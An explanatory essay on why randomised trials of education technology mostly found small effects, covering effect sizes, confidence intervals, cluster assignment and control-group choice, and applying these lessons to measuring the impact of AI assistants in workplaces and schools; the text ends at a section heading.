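# Why education technology trials found small effects, and how to measure the impact of AI

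## Randomised trials, effect sizes and evidence clearinghouses

Education technology is the software and equipment that schools buy to help pupils learn, such as maths practice programs, reading tutors, laptops and tablets. Since the early 2000s, public funders and charities, mainly in the United States and England, have paid for large experiments to test whether these products raise attainment. Most of those experiments found small effects or effects that researchers could not distinguish from zero. Smaller studies and studies by the products' developers often reported large effects.

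Organisations that put AI systems into classrooms, call centres and public offices now face the question those schools faced, and which impact studies are meant to answer, of how much better results are with the product than they would have been without it. The small effects of older software do not predict the effects of AI, which can do very different things. But the experience of measuring those effects, including the mistakes, is still useful, since a bad study can miss a real benefit as easily as it can show a false one.

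### Why researchers assign by lottery

A hypothetical public agency has 2,400 caseworkers, in 120 teams of 20, who check applications against the rules and write decisions. The agency is considering an AI assistant that summarises files and drafts letters, and its managers want to know whether the assistant improves the work.

The cheapest study would be to give the assistant to anyone who asks, wait six months, and compare the people who took it up with the people who didn't. Suppose the adopters close 12 cases a week and the others close 10. To measure the assistant's effect, the agency needs to know how many cases the adopters would have closed in the same months without it. Evaluators call this the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. If it were 11.5 cases a week, the assistant would have added only half a case, and the rest of the gap would have existed anyway because quick, keen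 people were more likely to sign up.

Schools have the same problem. Those that volunteer for a programme may have more effective teachers or more engaged parents, as the Education Endowment Foundation's *Evaluation glossary* points out, and might have improved faster even without it. The bias can also hide a real benefit. If the most overworked teams adopt the assistant first, they may look no better than other teams even though it helps them a great deal.

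In a randomised controlled trial, researchers draw lots to decide who is offered the assistant. The control group carries on as usual, here with the letter templates and search tools that caseworkers already have. Keen people and people with difficult files then end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, as do people with any trait that nobody recorded. The control group's average can therefore stand in for the counterfactual. Any difference at the end comes from the offer or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. Trials of generative AI at work rely on the same reasoning. In those that *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) covers, researchers randomly encouraged some workers to use a tool, often ChatGPT, and gave the others no access.

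Random assignment keeps the comparison fair only if the groups stay as assigned. If caseworkers who struggle with the assistant drop out of the study, the average result among those who remain rises and the assistant looks better than it is. For this reason, the What Works Clearinghouse (2022), a US government programme that grades education research, gives lower ratings to randomised trials that lose too many participants.

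### Effect size

A difference of half a case a week is hard to compare with a difference of five points on a reading test. To make such results comparable, researchers divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual results scatter around their average. On a bell-shaped curve, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average.

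effect size = (treated average − control average) ÷ standard deviation

In a worked example from the What Works Clearinghouse, 39 pupils who received a reading programme scored an average of 59.12 on a test, and 41 pupils who didn't receive it scored an average of 54.34. The difference is 4.78 points. The standard deviation (SD), pooled across the two groups, is 11.94, so the effect size is 4.78 ÷ 11.94, or 0.40 SD. A small correction for sample size doesn't change the rounded result. An effect this large would move a pupil from the middle of the control group to about its 66th percentile. Because the effect size depends on the spread of scores as much as on the gain, the same 4.78 points would be only 0.20 SD if scores varied twice as widely.

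*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations across 141 large trials of school programmes of all kinds. Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes* reports that, with an effect of this size, a randomly picked treated pupil outscores a randomly picked control pupil 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

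The two pupils' scores differ by 0.06 SD on average, but the standard deviation of the gap between two pupils' scores is √2, or about 1.41, times that of a single pupil's score. Dividing 0.06 by 1.41 gives 0.042, and 51.7 percent of a bell curve lies below the point 0.042 SD above its mean. The same calculation for an effect of 0.40 gives 61 percent.

An average of 0.06 is also a useful yardstick for studies that don't randomise. Researchers who cannot randomise often match each user with a non-user who has a similar background and similar earlier results. Matching does not account for traits missing from the records, such as enthusiasm, and researchers dispute how much this biases the results. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, think non-randomised designs deserve more use when the question is whether to adopt a widespread programme, partly because they are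 cheaper and can draw on far larger samples. They cite work by Weidmann and Miratrix, who estimated the effects of 14 English primary school programmes both from randomised trials and by matching, and found a typical bias of 0.03 SD.

A bias of 0.03 matters little for a programme whose effect is 0.30, but it is half of an effect of 0.06. Keeping the bias that small also depends on years of good test records, which English schools have and many workplaces don't. The result concerns differences between schools, and Sims and colleagues accept that selection among individual pupils is considerably harder to control for. Individual selection is also likely when each caseworker can choose whether to use an AI assistant.

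### Confidence intervals and what "not significant" means

Even a well-run trial gives an estimate that is partly due to chance. Evidence for Learning's *Statistical significance* gives two reasons. The people in the study may be unusual, and random assignment may have put slightly stronger people in one group. The second happened in the reading example, where the effect falls from 0.40 to 0.30 once the researchers account for how well each pupil read beforehand, because the treated pupils had started out a little ahead.

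Researchers express this uncertainty as a standard error, which is 0.22 for the unadjusted estimate of 0.40. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −0.04 to 0.84. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true effect. In practice, people read the interval as the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, which is good enough for most purposes.

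This interval barely includes zero, so by the usual convention the result is "not statistically significant". The p-value is .077, which means that if the programme did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 7.7 percent of such trials. The conventional threshold is 5 percent or less. The p-value is not the probability that the programme does nothing, although Evidence for Learning notes that both experts and lay people find the two very hard to distinguish.

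The researchers in the reading trial cannot rule out an effect of zero, because 80 pupils are too few, but their data fit an effect of 0.80 far better than one of −0.40. A headline could still describe the trial as finding "no significant effect", which a reader could easily take to mean that the programme failed. An imaginary trial with an estimate of 0.01 and an interval from −0.02 to 0.04 would also find no significant effect, but it would rule out any effect as large as 0.10. A buyer who needed an effect of 0.10 to justify the price would then know that the programme's effect was too small.

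Lortie-Forgues and Inglis give a starker example of a trial with an estimate of exactly zero and an interval from −0.25 to 0.25. The programme might be useless, or it might help or harm pupils by an amount that matters in practice. They call a trial uninformative when its findings are consistent with both an effective and an ineffective programme. Real trials can come close to being uninformative. The English trial of Embedding Formative Assessment, a training programme for teachers, produced an estimate of 0.10 SD, which is high for a large school trial, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.21. It would be a mistake to conclude from this result that the programme doesn't work.

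### The effect of the offer and the effect on users

Some caseworkers who get the assistant will never open it. That leaves two different quantities to estimate.

The effect of the offer, or intention-to-treat effect, is the average difference in outcomes between everyone who received the offer and everyone who did not, whether or not they used the product. Mathematica's *Estimation and Identification of the Complier Average Causal Effect Parameter* describes it as the quantity that education trials typically examine. The treated group's average includes non-users, which pulls the effect towards zero. The intention-to-treat effect is usually the right number for an agency deciding whether to buy the assistant for everybody, since some people will ignore it after the purchase too.

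The effect on users is the effect on people who used the product because they were offered it. Researchers estimate it by scaling up the effect of the offer according to how much the offer raised use. Dropping non-users from the treated group and comparing the rest with the control group would bring back the problem of adopters, because the remaining people chose to use the product. The main assumption behind the scaling is that the offer has no effect on people who don't use the product. This would fail if, for example, the training session for the assistant also taught caseworkers a better way to read a file.

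*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba with customer service agents who handle refunds and returns by chat. The company randomly gave some agents an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution as a text message. Agents could send the message, edit it or disregard it, so they decided how much AI their customers got. Ni and colleagues therefore report both the effect of access to the assistant and the effect of actual use. They call the second the local average treatment effect, which education researchers more often call the "complier average causal effect".

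### Assigning whole teams

It makes more sense for the agency to draw lots among its 120 teams than among its 2,400 individual caseworkers, so that 60 teams get the assistant and 60 carry on as before. Caseworkers on the same team share drafts and hand files to each other. If lots were drawn individually, someone without the assistant would soon be working from a colleague's AI summary. The control group would improve too, and the trial would understate the benefit. Evaluators call a group that goes into the draw as a unit a cluster. In education the cluster is usually a class or a school, often because a teacher can't easily run a new program with half the room.

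Individual assignment is fine where people work alone. Most of Alibaba's agents, for example, worked from home, and one agent's performance did not directly affect another's.

Members of a team share a manager, a caseload and habits, so 20 people from one team provide less information than 20 people from 20 different teams. This clustering is partly why school trials with thousands of pupils can still produce wide confidence intervals. The extreme case is a pilot in a single office. If only one team has the assistant, no analysis can separate the assistant's effect from that of the team's manager, and the What Works Clearinghouse rejects studies with only one teacher, class or school on one side of the comparison.

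People also move between groups. The clearinghouse gives the hypothetical example of a school that offers maths tutoring to some classes, where ambitious parents then get their children transferred into those classes. Caseworkers who like new software could similarly move to teams that have it. The agency can guard against this by fixing the list of people in each team before it announces the draw, and leaving later arrivals out of the analysis.

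The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, advises evaluators to look first for a way to run an experiment. It notes that this is easier than usual with digital products because the organisation controls who can log in and when. The organisation can also randomise when teams get access. The agency's other 60 teams could receive the assistant a year later, which may be easier to justify to staff than never giving it to them, but there is no control group once they have it.

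### Clearinghouses and evidence tiers

Few head teachers have time to check how a study handled participants who dropped out. Evidence clearinghouses do this for them by screening studies against fixed standards and publishing ratings or summaries.

The US Department of Education founded the What Works Clearinghouse in 2002. Its reviewers can give their top research rating to a well-run randomised trial, but only the second-highest to a study that compares matched groups, because matching reduces bias without reliably removing it. The rating reflects how well a study was designed and conducted, so a study can earn the top rating even if it finds that a product has a tiny effect.

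The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), set up in England in 2011, funds independent evaluations of how well programmes raise attainment and close the attainment gap, according to its *Evaluators Guide* (2025). Camilla Nevill, its head of evaluation, reported in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* that 190 programmes had been or were being evaluated, 150 of them by randomised trial, with more than half the schools in England taking part.

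The Every Student Succeeds Act, a US federal law of 2015, sorts evidence for school programmes into four tiers. Tier 1 is "strong" evidence, from experiments; Tier 2 is "moderate", from studies that compare similar groups without assigning them at random; Tier 3 is "promising", from correlations with statistical controls; and Tier 4 requires only a reasoned case for why the programme should work. Evidence for ESSA (2026), a website that rates programmes against these tiers, treated after-the-fact matching as correlational in its earlier standards, so a company that sold its software, waited a year and then matched its users with similar non-users could get no higher than Tier 3.

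## What large trials of education technology found

In the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002, the US Congress ordered a rigorous study with control groups to find out whether education technology raises attainment. The Department of Education hired the research organisations Mathematica and SRI International to run the study, which eventually cost about $14.4 million. Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues reported the first year's results in *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (2007). Pupils whose teachers had the software did about as well on tests as those whose teachers didn't.

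### The federal software study

Developers submitted 160 products. The department chose 16 after two panels of outside experts reviewed the candidates, and it favoured products with some earlier evidence that they worked. Officials knew that this preference could bias the study towards good results, but they didn't want to spend the money on products without such evidence. Twelve of the 16 had won or been nominated for awards. The software taught reading in first grade (ages six and seven) and fourth grade, maths in sixth grade, and algebra, mostly in ninth grade. Most products combined tutorials, practice exercises and short tests, and adjusted the material to each pupil's level.

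Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned teachers who had volunteered to one of two groups. One group got a product, training from its vendor, and any extra computers or memory the product needed. The other group taught as usual, with whatever software they already had. Because each school had teachers in both groups, a strong head teacher or a poor neighbourhood affected both groups alike. The first year covered 33 districts, 132 schools and 439 teachers (428 in some of the tables), and 9,424 pupils took standardised tests in both autumn and spring.

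| Group | Pupils | Logged use per pupil over the year | Effect size (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade reading | 2,619 | 29 hours | 0.03 | .34 |
| Fourth-grade reading | 2,265 | 7 hours for one product, 20 for another | 0.02 | .48 |
| Sixth-grade maths | 3,136 | 17 hours | 0.07 | .15 |
| Algebra | 1,404 | 15 hours | −0.06 | .33 |

None of the four effects is statistically significant. The p-value for sixth-grade maths implies a 95 percent interval from about −0.03 to 0.17, and the intervals for the other three groups end lower. Earlier reviews of software studies had reported far larger averages. Dynarski and colleagues cite one with an average effect of 0.30 on final exams, and another with 0.35 for reading and 0.45 for maths. The federal study rules out effects of that size for these groups of products, as ordinary schools used them in their first year, but it does not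 rule out an effect of 0.10 in first-grade reading or sixth-grade maths.

Pupils had plenty of room to improve in algebra. In autumn they answered about 31 percent of the questions correctly, and guessing alone would have scored 25 percent. By spring the control group had reached only 38 percent and the software group 35 percent, before statistical adjustment, so the average pupil could answer one or two more questions after a year of algebra.

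The products did change lessons. In first-grade classes, observers saw pupils working individually in 84 percent of the intervals they recorded while the software was in use, compared with 40 percent in control classes. Teachers also liked the products, and 92 percent of the first-grade teachers said they would use theirs again. Lesson visits and teacher surveys alone would have given a much better impression of the software than the test scores justify.

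Results also varied a great deal from school to school. In one district, the sixth-grade effects ranged from almost −0.40 to 0.40. Each school had only a few teachers in the study, so a large gap could easily arise because the random draw gave the software to the better teacher. The range therefore doesn't establish that the software worked well in some schools and did harm in others. The researchers found few features of schools and classes that went with larger effects. Effects were larger in first grade where there were fewer pupils per teacher, and in fourth grade where teachers used the product more.

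### The industry's objections

Trotter (2007) collected the early criticism in *Major Study on Software Stirs Debate*, an article for *Education Week*. The most common objection was that pupils spent only about 10 percent of their reading or maths lessons on the software. Margaret Honey, who had advised on the study's design, said she was baffled that anyone expected such light use to have a major impact. Mark Dynarski, the lead researcher, replied that the teachers had received training and support, and that the 10 percent reflected their professional judgement of how much to use the software.

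Both of them have a point. Teachers decide how much the software is used, so Dynarski's figure is the right one for a district deciding whether to buy it. It is much weaker evidence of what the software could do if pupils used it as the vendors intended. In sixth-grade maths, the vendors recommended between 120 and 225 minutes a week. The 17 logged hours come to about 40 minutes a week over the 25 weeks that the average teacher used a product.

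These results don't establish whether more use would have helped. In fourth grade, an extra 17 hours of use was associated with an effect about 0.10 SD larger. Sixth-grade maths showed no such relationship, and in algebra heavier use was associated with lower effects, though not significantly so after correcting for the number of relationships tested. This evidence isn't experimental, because teachers decided how much to use the software, and those who saw their pupils improving may have used it more for that reason.

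THE Journal's *DOE Software Study* (2007) reports further complaints from the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade body. The association argued that vendors had too little opportunity to train teachers over the year, that some products didn't match the local curriculum, and that the first year of any technology is too early to judge. The curriculum complaint is hard to assess from outside. The study did find a problem with training. At the end of the initial sessions, 95 percent of first-grade teachers felt well prepared, but by mid-autumn only 60 percent thought the sessions had been enough. The vendors were responsible for that training and for support during the year.

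Other trade groups pointed to programmes that had done better, such as eMINTS, which gives teachers equipment, a curriculum and more than 200 hours of professional development. Its pupils reportedly scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher than those in control classrooms. That may be a real gain, but eMINTS is very different from the products in the federal study, where first-grade teachers had about one day of initial training. Comparing the whole package with ordinary teaching also can't show how much of the gain came from the technology.

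Companies also objected that the researchers had pooled results across products, which hid any good ones. Developers had joined knowing that the results would be pooled, but the department changed the plan for the second year. The change made it possible to check both this complaint and the complaint that the first year was too early.

### Results by product, and after a second year

*Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues, 2009) reported separate results for ten products, combining pupils from both years. Only LeapTrack, a fourth-grade reading supplement, had a statistically significant positive effect. It raised scores by 1.97 points (interval 0.48 to 3.46) on a scale with a national standard deviation of about 21. That is roughly 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile.

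The evidence for LeapTrack is only suggestive, because one good result among ten products may be luck. LeapTrack's interval implies a p-value of about .01. If none of the ten products had any effect, there would still be about a one in ten chance that at least one would produce a result that extreme in either direction.

The results also don't show that the other nine products failed. Larson Pre-Algebra's estimate was 2.37 points, larger than LeapTrack's, but its interval ran from −0.86 to 5.60. Destination Reading's estimate was 1.91 points, almost the same as LeapTrack's, with an interval from −1.56 to 5.38. Too few schools used each of these products for the study to distinguish a useful effect from no effect. The pooled results are fairly precise about the effect of software in general, but most of the results for individual products are too imprecise to help anyone choose between them.

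Campuzano and colleagues tested the effect of experience by following 115 teachers who stayed in the study for a second year with new pupils. The software's effects did not change significantly in reading, became more negative in sixth-grade maths, and improved in algebra. Viadero (2009) reports in *Reading, Math Software Found to Have Little Effect on Scores* that the algebra gains among these teachers were about the size of LeapTrack's.

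The algebra result gives some support to the claim that one year is too short. Cognitive Tutor, one of the two algebra products, also did better in the second year of a later, larger trial. But the 115 teachers were only 27 percent of the original group and may not have been typical. In sixth grade, for example, the software's first-year effect was negative in their classes but slightly positive across all teachers. Experience did not always lead to more use either. Among first-graders, average use fell from about 43 hours to 20, and the researchers couldn't find out why because they didn't visit classrooms in the second year.

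After the second report, Honey objected to the method itself, because large experiments average over differences in teachers, schools and resources that matter for learning. An average can hide a product that works well in the right conditions, but a school can't act on that until someone identifies those conditions, and the study's attempts to identify them had little success. Dynarski said of the near-zero result, "I'm not sure that the right answer isn't zero."

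### Laptops in Peru

The federal study tested software in schools that mostly had computers already. One Laptop per Child, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, aimed to improve learning by giving children the computers themselves. Governments in some 40 countries handed out its durable laptops, which cost about $200 each. Peru bought the most, about 902,000.

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017) analysed a randomised trial in 318 rural Peruvian primary schools. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and pupils used computers much more at school and at home. After 15 months, the researchers found no effect on maths or language scores.

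Fifteen months might be too short to see an effect, because teachers could need years to work computers into their lessons, and children who grow up with a laptop might benefit only later. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024), in *Laptops in the Long-Run*, tested both ideas in a different set of 531 schools, 296 of which had received laptops through a lottery. They followed the schools' results in national second-grade exams from 2009 to 2016, and tracked individual pupils through secondary school and into university.

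Exam results did not improve over time. The average estimates were slightly negative, and the intervals ruled out gains larger than 0.05 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in reading, which excludes nearly any gain a ministry might have hoped for. Some control schools also received laptops from 2011 onwards, which would shrink any difference in results between the groups. But they had only 0.4 laptops per pupil by 2019, so most of the difference in laptop access remained.

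There was weak evidence of harm. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year was 1 percentage point lower in the laptop schools. Pupils there were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to finish primary school on time, but that result was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. The later version, *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects on finishing primary or secondary school.

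A survey in 140 of the schools gives a fairly clear idea of what went wrong. Teachers in the laptop schools were more likely to have had training, but their digital skills were no better than those of other teachers, and they used computers in lessons only a little more. Pupils became much better at operating the laptops, by 0.40 SD, but did no better on tests of reasoning and verbal fluency. The laptops came with about 200 e-books and 39 applications but no internet connection, and pupils could have one without using it to practise skills such as fractions.

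Other evidence from Peru suggests that schools may adapt to technology slowly. Cueto and colleagues cite research by Lakdawala and others on schools that received an internet connection. Scores in those schools rose by 0.02 to 0.03 SD after one year and by 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five. The research didn't use a lottery, so other changes in the connected schools could explain part of the growth. Still, it's a reason not to assume that effects missing after one year will never appear.

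### What the reviews found

A meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, gives a broader picture of the industry than two large trials can. In 2013 Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin published one on software and other technology for school maths. They included only studies that had a control group, ran for at least 12 weeks and did not use tests that favoured the software group. That left 74 studies with 56,886 pupils.

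Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Mathematics/ Effectiveness of Technology* (2021) found an average effect of about 0.16 SD. Programs that supplemented ordinary lessons did best, at 0.19. Systems that mainly tested pupils and managed their assignments averaged 0.09, and complete courses built around software averaged 0.06.

Clearinghouse Unterricht's *Förderung von Schülerleistung im Fach Mathematik* (2018), a German university review of the meta-analysis, shows that the average effect varied widely by type of study. Randomised studies averaged 0.08 and non-randomised ones 0.20. Studies with more than 250 pupils averaged 0.12 and smaller ones 0.26. The randomised average is close to what the federal study found in sixth-grade maths. It is also close to the 0.06 that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis found across large trials of all kinds of school programmes, so software seems to have done about as well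 as most other things schools try.

Newer studies have also found small effects. Morrison, Borokhovski and colleagues (2024), in *A Quantitative Synthesis of Outcomes of Educational Technology Approaches in K-12 Mathematics*, found an average effect of 0.12 SD in research from 2004 to 2024. They excluded tests written by the researchers and required studies to count all the pupils who started. Even under those rules, effects were larger in small studies, in non-randomised studies and in studies paid for by the developer, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *A Quantitative Synthesis of Outcomes of Educational Technology Approaches to K-12 Mathematics* (2021). Effects were also larger for programs that adapted to pupils' answers and where schools followed the designers' plan closely.

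Some average effects are higher for reading software. *The Effects of Educational Technology Interventions on Literacy in Elementary School* covers 119 studies and reports averages of 0.33 for decoding words, 0.23 for reading comprehension and 0.81 for writing. These figures pool randomised and non-randomised studies, and the maths reviews show how much that can change an average. The writing figure is also so far above anything in the large trials that it would be unwise to plan around it.

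*Upgrading Education with Technology* (Escueta, Nickow and colleagues, 2020) concentrated instead on experiments and similarly strong designs. It separated the supply of computers and internet access from programs that teach a subject. Access alone generally did little for school attainment, as in Peru. Programs that let pupils practise at their own level often helped, particularly in maths. "Education technology" is thus too broad a category to have one effect, and an average across it depends heavily on which studies the reviewer includes.

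### Programs with larger effects

The best-known exception is Mindspark, an Indian program that tests what each pupil can do and sets exercises at that level. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019), in *Disrupting Education?*, studied it at after-school centres in Delhi. They recruited 619 pupils, mostly from government middle schools, and awarded free places by lottery. Pupils spent half of each 90-minute session on the software and half in a small group with a teaching assistant. After about four and a half months, the offer of a place had raised scores by 0.37 SD in maths and 0.23 SD in Hindi.

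These effects are very large for a randomised trial, but the control group had no equivalent to the 90 extra minutes. The lottery shows that the package worked, but not how much the software, the assistant and the extra time each contributed. Many of the pupils were also years behind the curriculum their schools taught, so ordinary lessons may have taught them little. A program that starts from what a pupil knows can help much more in that situation than in a class where most pupils can follow the teacher.

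After-school centres are hard to provide across a whole state, so *Adapting for Scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) tested the software within the normal timetable of government schools in Rajasthan. Pupils gained roughly 0.2 SD in both subjects over about 18 months, which was slower than in Delhi but substantial by the standards of large trials.

ASSISTments, a more modest product, is a free American website on which pupils do the maths homework their teacher has set, often from the usual textbook. Pupils find out at once whether each answer is right, and the teacher gets a report on which problems the class found difficult. *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement* (Roschelle, Feng and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial in 43 schools in Maine, which found an effect of 0.18 SD at the end of seventh grade. Maine already gave every seventh-grader a laptop, so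 the control group had laptops too, and the trial tested the effect of the homework software and the training that came with it.

*Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support* (Feng, Huang and Collins, 2023) reported on a second trial, in North Carolina, which the pandemic disrupted. Pupils who had used the site in seventh grade scored about 0.10 SD higher on the state maths test a year later. The effect was smaller than in Maine, but a gain still measurable after a year is unusual.

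Practice at the right level and quick feedback can't fully explain why these programs did better than the products in the federal study. Every first-grade reading product in that study adapted its lessons to the pupil and gave feedback during practice, yet LeapTrack was the only one of the study's ten products with a clear gain. Extra time isn't enough either. Fourth-grade teachers with the software spent an hour a week more on reading than the control teachers, but their pupils' scores were about the same.

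What the software replaced may better explain why the results differed. In Maine it replaced homework that pupils did without knowing whether their answers were right. In Delhi it filled hours when pupils would otherwise have had no such teaching, and in Rajasthan it took time from lessons that were too advanced for many of them. In the federal study it mostly took time from a trained teacher giving an ordinary lesson at roughly the right level, which is much harder to improve on.

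The programs also had a fixed slot in the week, so regular use didn't depend on a teacher remembering to book the computer room. Someone was also there to act on the software's results, such as a teacher going over the previous night's difficult problems or an assistant working with a small group. Cueto and colleagues see a similar pattern in other trials, where learning programs did better than computers alone, especially in after-school sessions that added teaching time. But this pattern comes from a handful of successes and was picked out after the results were known. A trial that gave all schools the software but only some of them a fixed slot would be much better evidence.

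### Why the averages are small

One explanation is that most products added little to ordinary teaching. Pupils may have learned a good deal from the software, but the control group may have learned just as much from the teacher in the same hours. The near-zero results would then be correct, and the right response would be to build better products or use the existing ones where the alternative is worse. If this explanation is right, pupils who use the software heavily should do no better than the control group, even on a test of only the topics it covers. To check, researchers would have to choose at random which pupils are encouraged to use the software more.

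Another explanation is that the software helped, but the trials diluted the benefit or missed it. Suppose a year of ordinary maths teaching is worth 0.40 SD, and pupils learn twice as much in an hour on the software as in an hour with the teacher. If they spend 10 percent of their maths time on it, they will finish the year only 0.04 SD ahead. The researchers estimated that the smallest effect the sixth-grade study had a good chance of detecting was 0.13 SD, so the study would probably have found no significant effect from this software.

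Besides low use, a trial's measured effect can shrink because control classes use similar software. This happened to some extent in first grade, where three quarters of the control teachers used another reading product. But their use averaged only 10 hours a year, compared with about 50 hours of software in the treatment classes by the teachers' own reports, so it can't account for much of the missing effect. A broad test can also miss progress on a narrow set of skills, and a one-year trial can end before teachers have learned to use the software well. If dilution is the main reason the effects were small, they should grow when researchers remove its causes one at a time, for example by randomly assigning some schools to a fixed schedule or by adding a test closer to what the pupils practised.

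It is also possible that the large effects people expected were never real. Dynarski and colleagues describe an earlier review in which half of the technology studies had fewer than 50 pupils. They also describe a trial of Fast ForWord, a language program, in which researchers affiliated with its distributor assigned pupils at random but then dropped those who did not complete the program, by the vendor's own definition of completion. When Rouse and Krueger ran an independent randomised trial, they found a small gain on a computer-based language measure and none on a standardised reading test.

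The gap between small and large studies in the reviews is consistent with this explanation, but also with dilution. A small study may report a larger effect by chance, because it was badly designed, or because the developer's staff were there to make sure every pupil used the program properly. In Cheung and Slavin's review, studies whose authors described good implementation had an average effect of 0.26 SD, compared with 0.12 SD for those describing less exact implementation. This difference is also ambiguous, because authors with a disappointing result have more reason to mention that teachers didn't follow the plan.

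To separate inflation from dilution, researchers need studies of the same product that differ in one respect at a time. If a developer's study finds a much larger effect than an independent one even when both have similar use, the same test and complete follow-up, something other than implementation is inflating the developer's result. If the gap closes once use is equal, the earlier gains were probably real, and the large trials found smaller ones because ordinary classrooms used the product less.

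## Choosing the comparison

The large education trials measured each product's effect by comparing pupils who had it with pupils who had something else. In Maine the control group had laptops and ordinary homework, in Delhi it had no equivalent lessons, and in the federal study most first-grade teachers in the control group used another reading product. When the hypothetical agency tests its AI assistant, the control teams will have letter templates and a search tool, and they may well have free chatbots on their phones. The assistant's measured effect would be larger if the control teams had only the templates than if they also had the chatbots.

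### Control groups that improve

*Evidence-Based Practices in a Changing World* (Lemons, Fuchs and colleagues, 2014) brought together five randomised trials of one kindergarten reading programme, in which children practise in pairs alongside their ordinary lessons. The trials involved 2,591 pupils over nine years, and the later control groups scored much higher than the earlier ones.

Suppose pupils on such a programme finish the year with 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 20. If the control pupils score 50, the effect is 0.50 SD. If the control pupils in a later trial score 57 and the programme pupils still score 60, the effect is 0.15 SD. The programme teaches as much as before, and both results are correct for their own year. A school choosing a programme now needs the second figure, but the brochure is likely to give the first. Control scores may also have risen because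 the later trials included different children, so the rise doesn't prove that ordinary teaching improved.

With AI, the control group can change during a single study. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running studies of how much AI improves human performance. They describe two ways AI reaches people who are supposed to be without it. In spillover, people in the control group learn from those who have the tool, for example by copying their methods. In contamination, they break the rules and use the tool, or one like it, themselves. Anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot, whereas in a drug trial, as one interviewee pointed out, patients in the control group probably can't get the drug.

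Randomly assigning whole teams, as the agency plans to do, limits spillover but doesn't stop people in the control group from using chatbots on their phones. Whether that is a problem depends on what the agency wants to know. If it is deciding whether to pay for the assistant, free chatbots are part of business as usual, and the trial should let staff keep using them. If it wants to know how much AI in general helps with casework, the trial will underestimate the effect, by roughly half if half the control group uses something just as good.

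A small effect in an AI trial can therefore mean that the product does little, or that the control group already had most of its benefits. Readers can't tell which unless the researchers say what the control group used. Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that in studies of Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, the control group still had editors that completed lines for them, so the studies measured what Copilot added to those older tools.

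### Treated groups that get more than the product

The opposite error is to give the treated group the product plus several other kinds of help, and then credit the product with the whole effect. A trial in Nigeria shows how easily this can happen. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) studied a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, here a general chatbot running on GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. Pupils with a place scored 0.23 SD higher in English than pupils without one, and 0.31 SD higher on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI.

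These are large effects for six weeks. But, as in Delhi, the control group had no after-school sessions, so the trial measured the combined effect of the chatbot, the extra hours of English and the teacher's attention. Six weeks of extra English with a teacher and a textbook would probably have raised scores too. De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, which may fairly describe the whole programme but doesn't show how much Copilot contributed.

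A third group would have separated the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the extra sessions. Suppose some pupils had attended the same sessions with the same teachers, but used printed exercises instead of the chatbot. If, hypothetically, they had finished 0.15 SD ahead of the control group, the chatbot would account for the remaining 0.08 SD of the 0.23 SD gain in English. If they had finished level with the control group, it would account for the whole gain. The extra group costs money, and it needs to be large because the difference between two kinds of session is likely to be smaller than the difference between a session and no session. A ministry doesn't need this group if it intends to buy the whole programme, but the trial doesn't justify expecting a gain of 0.23 SD from handing out chatbot accounts without changing the timetable.

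Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, removed the extra time instead. They gave 211 American undergraduates a short introductory reading on an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and up to 35 minutes to learn about it and write an essay. For each time slot, the researchers ran two computer labs and drew lots to decide which could use AI. Students in the AI labs scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. Since both groups spent the same time learning on average, more study time can't explain the gain.

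That comparison is clean, but it excludes AI's effect on how long students work. A student at home who finishes an essay in half the time may spend the time saved studying or going out. Contractor and Reyes say they measured what students learn from a fixed amount of time. A college that wants to know what happens when it gives every student an AI account needs a trial in which students also choose how long to work.

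Even small differences between the groups, apart from the AI itself, can affect the result. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant in a sidebar while they solved fractions, then removed it without warning. On the next three problems, this group solved 57 percent, against 73 percent for a control group that had never had AI, a difference of 0.42 SD. But the control group had never had a sidebar, so the sudden change of screen may have put the AI group off. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the control group a matching sidebar and used a pretest to exclude people on the basis of ability. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 percent, or 0.19 SD. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell how much of the original gap was due to the sidebar, but the smaller figure is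 safer to quote.

Workplace pilots tend to come with much bigger extras, such as a training day, a project manager and close attention from senior staff. If the agency's training day includes advice on how to read a case file, the control teams should get that advice too.

### What the control group should have

For its trial, the agency could choose any of these comparisons.

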